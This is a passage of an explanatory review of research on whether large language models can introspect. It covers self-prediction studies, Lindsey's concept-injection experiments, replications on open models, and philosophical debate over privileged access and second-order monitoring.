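This is good evidence that the models were judging style. Their failure to detect the temperature is weak evidence about whether they have privileged access to their internal states, because the software applies temperature after the network has finished computing, and the network never receives the setting directly. A model could still infer something about the temperature by noticing that it had considered the tokens in its sentence unlikely, but these models apparently did not do that.

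Song and colleagues mention "Looking Inward" as evidence that larger models can have privileged access after fine-tuning, but it is hard to see how self-prediction meets their own definition. A third party who wants to know the second letter of the animal a model would name can ask the model for an animal and look. This takes about as much effort as asking the hypothetical question and is far more reliable, since the fine-tuned models were right only about half the time. Song and colleagues themselves do not count a model prompting itself and inspecting the result as privileged access, because an outsider can do the same.

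Self-prediction meets other versions of the requirement more easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) also builds on the temperature study, but its outsider knows only the model's input and output texts. Under its definition, a model has strict privileged access to something if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, and that outsider cannot reliably do so. An outsider who may read old answers but not request new ones is in much the same position as M2. So whether "Looking Inward" found privileged access depends partly on whether the observer may run the model.

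### Is anyone introspecting?

Daria Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the lightweight account leaves out what makes introspection special. *Missing the Subject* makes three objections, each meant to work even if the previous one fails.

The first is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova points out that different parts of a network, in different data centers, may handle successive steps of one conversation. The chat history connects these steps, and the model reads it afresh each time. Even Derek Parfit, who thought that personal identity consists of nothing more than psychological connections over time, required those connections to have the right kind of cause, and Zakharova doubts that a written record is enough. On this view, a chatbot that talks about its feelings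 is like a character in a novel who keeps an introspective diary but cannot introspect, because the character does not exist.

This objection hardly affects the experiments in "Looking Inward". A co-author explained in the LessWrong discussion that a model's inner state is by default lost from one token to the next, except for what the model has written down, and that the team therefore studied introspection within a single forward pass. Zakharova concedes that a subject might exist for only that long and still introspect. The objection is a bigger problem for the hope that models could one day tell us about their suffering or unmet desires, which presumably belong to a subject that lasts longer than one token.

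The second objection starts from a remark by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A person who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry one is somebody else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The temperature reports lack it because the model bases its judgment on a piece of text that would support the same judgment if another model had written it. Zakharova compares this to a person who rereads their own paragraph about elephants, finds it muddled, and concludes that they must have been anxious when they wrote it. Zakharova also suggested testing whether models judge their own output better than that of others, which is essentially what Song, Lederman and colleagues did.

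Self-prediction is different because the model has no text to inspect when it predicts the second letter of an animal it has not yet named. But "Looking Inward" also contains a misidentification. In cross-prediction, GPT-4o learned, though not very well, to answer questions about what "you" would do by saying what Llama would do. A correct answer to a question about "you" therefore does not show that a model has identified itself as the subject of the answer. This fits Thane's account, in which M1 does not need to think about who is answering.

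Zakharova's last objection is that the lightweight account counts far too much as introspection. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose work Zakharova groups with that of Comsa and Shanahan, define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behavior. A smart heating system monitors each room's temperature, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that room temperatures are not mental states. But if the readings happened to track a person's moods, that person could "introspect" by checking the thermostat, which seems absurd. Kammerer and Frankish exclude scientists who learn about their own minds by applying a theory to brain scans, but Zakharova finds no principle in their account that separates such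 cases from real introspection.

Binder and colleagues' definition excludes the thermostat, since anyone can read it, but the general problem remains because the definition rules out certain sources of knowledge and accepts all others. A phone that shows 40% battery correctly reports a fact about itself that a better phone, given all of the manufacturer's data about the first, could not report. If the definition applied to phones, the battery indicator would meet it. Song and colleagues noticed a similar gap in their own proposal, which a model could satisfy with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron, and they suggest adding a rule that excludes such low-level states. "Looking Inward" has no such rule, and its definition does not require the fact to concern an internal state.

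## The view that introspection means reading internal states

Binder and colleagues tested predictions about behavior because nobody could check a model's statements about its inner states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way to check such statements by putting a known state into the model, so that researchers know what a correct report would be. He published experiments based on this idea in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

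### Lindsey's four criteria

On Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so does not meet this criterion.
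3. Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. This excludes a model that rereads its own odd answers and works out that something is wrong.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its own state internally, and the report comes from that.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because it is inclined to say that word. The sentence is true, but the model did not recognize anything about its state until it had finished writing.

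To get around this, Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an urge to say "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes". Lindsey concedes that this test provides only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

### How concept injection works

To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a pattern v that roughly represents bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey adds this pattern to the activations h at one layer of the network, multiplied by a strength α:

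h′ = h + αv

In that conversation, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the answers. A successful answer must be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept. The claim must come before any mention of the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

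In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of Anthropic's released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns worked less well, and the model noticed only 9 of 100 even at a much greater strength.

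Most trials failed. The model often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made it incoherent. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model's response was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, which suggests it was not claiming detections just to be able to discuss the injected concept.

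### Words put in the model's mouth

Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier internal states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer such as "bread" into the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the answer was an accident.

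Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled answer. This time, Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have this effect. The timing suggests the model was checking the word against what it had been about to say.

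This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts was. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to observe themselves.

### A different name for self-prediction

Lindsey accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. But Lindsey wants to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and self-prediction concerns what a model would do. Lindsey calls the broader usage "not unreasonable" but prefers "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation" for what "Looking Inward" measured.

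Lindsey also finds Binder and colleagues' definition too weak, because it counts a model as introspecting even if it learns about itself by reading its own outputs. This objection applies more to the definition than to the experiment, which gave the models none of their own outputs to read.

In concept injection, researchers change a particular internal state without changing the text, so they can show that a report depends on that state. Someone who reads only the prompt cannot tell whether there was an injection. Thane's objection to self-prediction has no obvious counterpart here. A model can find the third letter of its answer by answering a question about countries, but it cannot find out that way whether someone has altered its activations.

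Self-prediction tests models under fairly ordinary conditions, whereas models never encounter injected concepts in training. Lindsey says it is unclear how the injection results apply to more natural settings. "Looking Inward" compared each model with an outside model that had studied its behavior. Other researchers can repeat this comparison through a commercial fine-tuning service, but injection requires access to a model's activations, which only Anthropic has for Claude.

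The press also covered concept injection. In November, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) presented introspection to general readers as a question about injecting "thoughts" into models. Neither the headline nor the summary beneath it mentions self-prediction.

### Hidden abilities in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some of these models are better at detecting injections than their usual answers suggest.

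In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Because they had written the first exchange themselves, the model could not find clues in its own words and had to rely on what the network had stored.

When they asked the question with no added context, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The document therefore did more than encourage the model to say yes. Texts of similar length about gardening or human introspection helped less.

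The effect varied between models, however. For Llama 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers also estimated what the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would have answered if its computation had stopped at earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% near the end of the network and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

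*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, suggests one reason models might suppress such answers. Training teaches them to refuse some requests, and may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind refusals from Google's Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The researchers then trained a single vector to improve the model's answers and added it on every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 concepts not used in training, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. Because the vector was the same on every trial, the information about whether there had been an injection had to come from the rest of the network. Binder had suggested that fine-tuning for self-prediction draws out an existing ability, and this experiment is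 stronger evidence for the same idea. But the researchers trained the vector on the correct answers to this task, so the result does not show how well Gemma detects injections without the vector.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald had helped write the reply to Comsa and Shanahan, which argued that introspection requires privileged access. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen3-235B reported detecting 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer.

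The model's wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers injected. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 405B. Wrong guesses came early in the answer, after about 12 words, while correct ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept far less often at later layers.

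Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. If a model eventually says "bread", it does so because the continuing injection pushes it toward the word. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent explanations for their own behavior. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the detection real and tentatively conclude that open models can introspect.

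Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more evidence that a model retains information about which concept was injected. After stopping the injection, they gave their Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the most favorable prompt, it picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can remain in a network and affect its choice from a list without the model recognizing that anyone put them there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their findings.

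### Are the models just more likely to say yes?

An injection might disturb a model enough to change its usual "no" into a "yes". Lindsey's controls count against this for Opus 4.1, but open models give more reason for concern. At one of the settings where Qwen3-235B detected injections well, it said yes 29% of the time when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at the same layers, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

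*Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay, also compares the introspection question with unrelated factual ones. It sets two conditions for distinguishing introspection from reports that merely correlate with an internal state, and argues that current open models meet neither.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* partly answers this with evidence that detection does not depend on a single direction in the activations that favors "yes". The researchers took the difference between two easily detected concepts and injected both that pattern and its exact opposite. In 23.3% of cases both triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction.

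They also traced how Gemma detects an injection. What they call gate features push the network toward answering "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each responding weakly to a particular kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the most important gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that Gemma's answer depends on a real check for disturbances, however the check works.

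### The demand for second-order monitoring

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that concept injection tests privileged access. But they argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because a language model uses its internal states for everything it does.

They also require second-order monitoring, meaning that a model must represent its own states as such, not just be affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect injections reliably without monitoring its states in this sense. By this standard, "Looking Inward" shows privileged access but not introspection, since a model could predict its behavior just by simulating it.

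This is a demanding view of introspection, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers hold others. Alex Byrne, for example, argues that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On this view, the shortcut Thane described might be close to what people do when they introspect. Singh and colleagues set these accounts aside because they are easier to satisfy and, in their view, do not motivate claims that models have introspective awareness.

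Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. It did better than chance, apparently by consulting its own activations. But in their first experiments, Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do as well using only the input, before the network had processed it. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. They found a similar problem in a study of how models weigh their own knowledge against false statements in a prompt. These results remove the main reason for thinking that the models consulted their internal states, though they do not prove that the models ignored them.

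The classifiers do not affect Lindsey's results, because the prompt contains no information about the injection, so Singh and colleagues devised another test for those results. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they injected nothing. Llama 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both detected real injections, often called this an injection too. The researchers then had the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama did about as well as chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from an injection.

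This is a serious problem for the claim that these models recognize injections as injections, but less so for the claim that they notice something about their own states. Someone who cannot stop thinking about bread may be right about the thought and wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that a model could monitor its states without knowing the source of what it finds. They do not claim to have shown that the models cannot introspect.

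Lindsey had already proposed anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether detecting an anomaly in one's own activations counts as introspection, much like Thane's dispute with "Looking Inward".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that models can report interventions, not that models have second-order monitoring. They leave open whether their Qwen model could tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. One of their results suggests it might struggle, since it did about as well when they falsely told it in the prompt that they had fine-tuned its weights.

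Singh and colleagues think that evidence about how models work internally is needed to settle the question, and they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step. The circuit in that paper is far more complex than their imaginary program, but it could still have the same kind of function, switching off a default "no" when the activations are abnormal. To show second-order monitoring, researchers would also need to find something in the network that represents the abnormal state as the model's own.

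### Shiller's review

On December 4, 2026, Derek Shiller published a review of a year of this research, also posted on the blog of Eleos AI, where Robert Long works. Lindsey had credited Shiller with inspiring one of the control experiments in the 2025 paper. For the review, Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, tested explanations that do not involve introspection, and examined how correct answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states.

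Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The question remains open because the most plausible candidates for introspection are proprietary models that outsiders cannot examine in the same way. But since open models produce similar results without clear evidence of introspection, Shiller argues that researchers with special access should have to show that their models are different.

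The argument assumes that training is not likely to produce introspection in models, and someone who disagreed might place the burden of proof elsewhere. Either way, an explanation that works for Llama or Qwen may not apply to Claude. Anthropic could test whether it does by giving Claude the same choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention.
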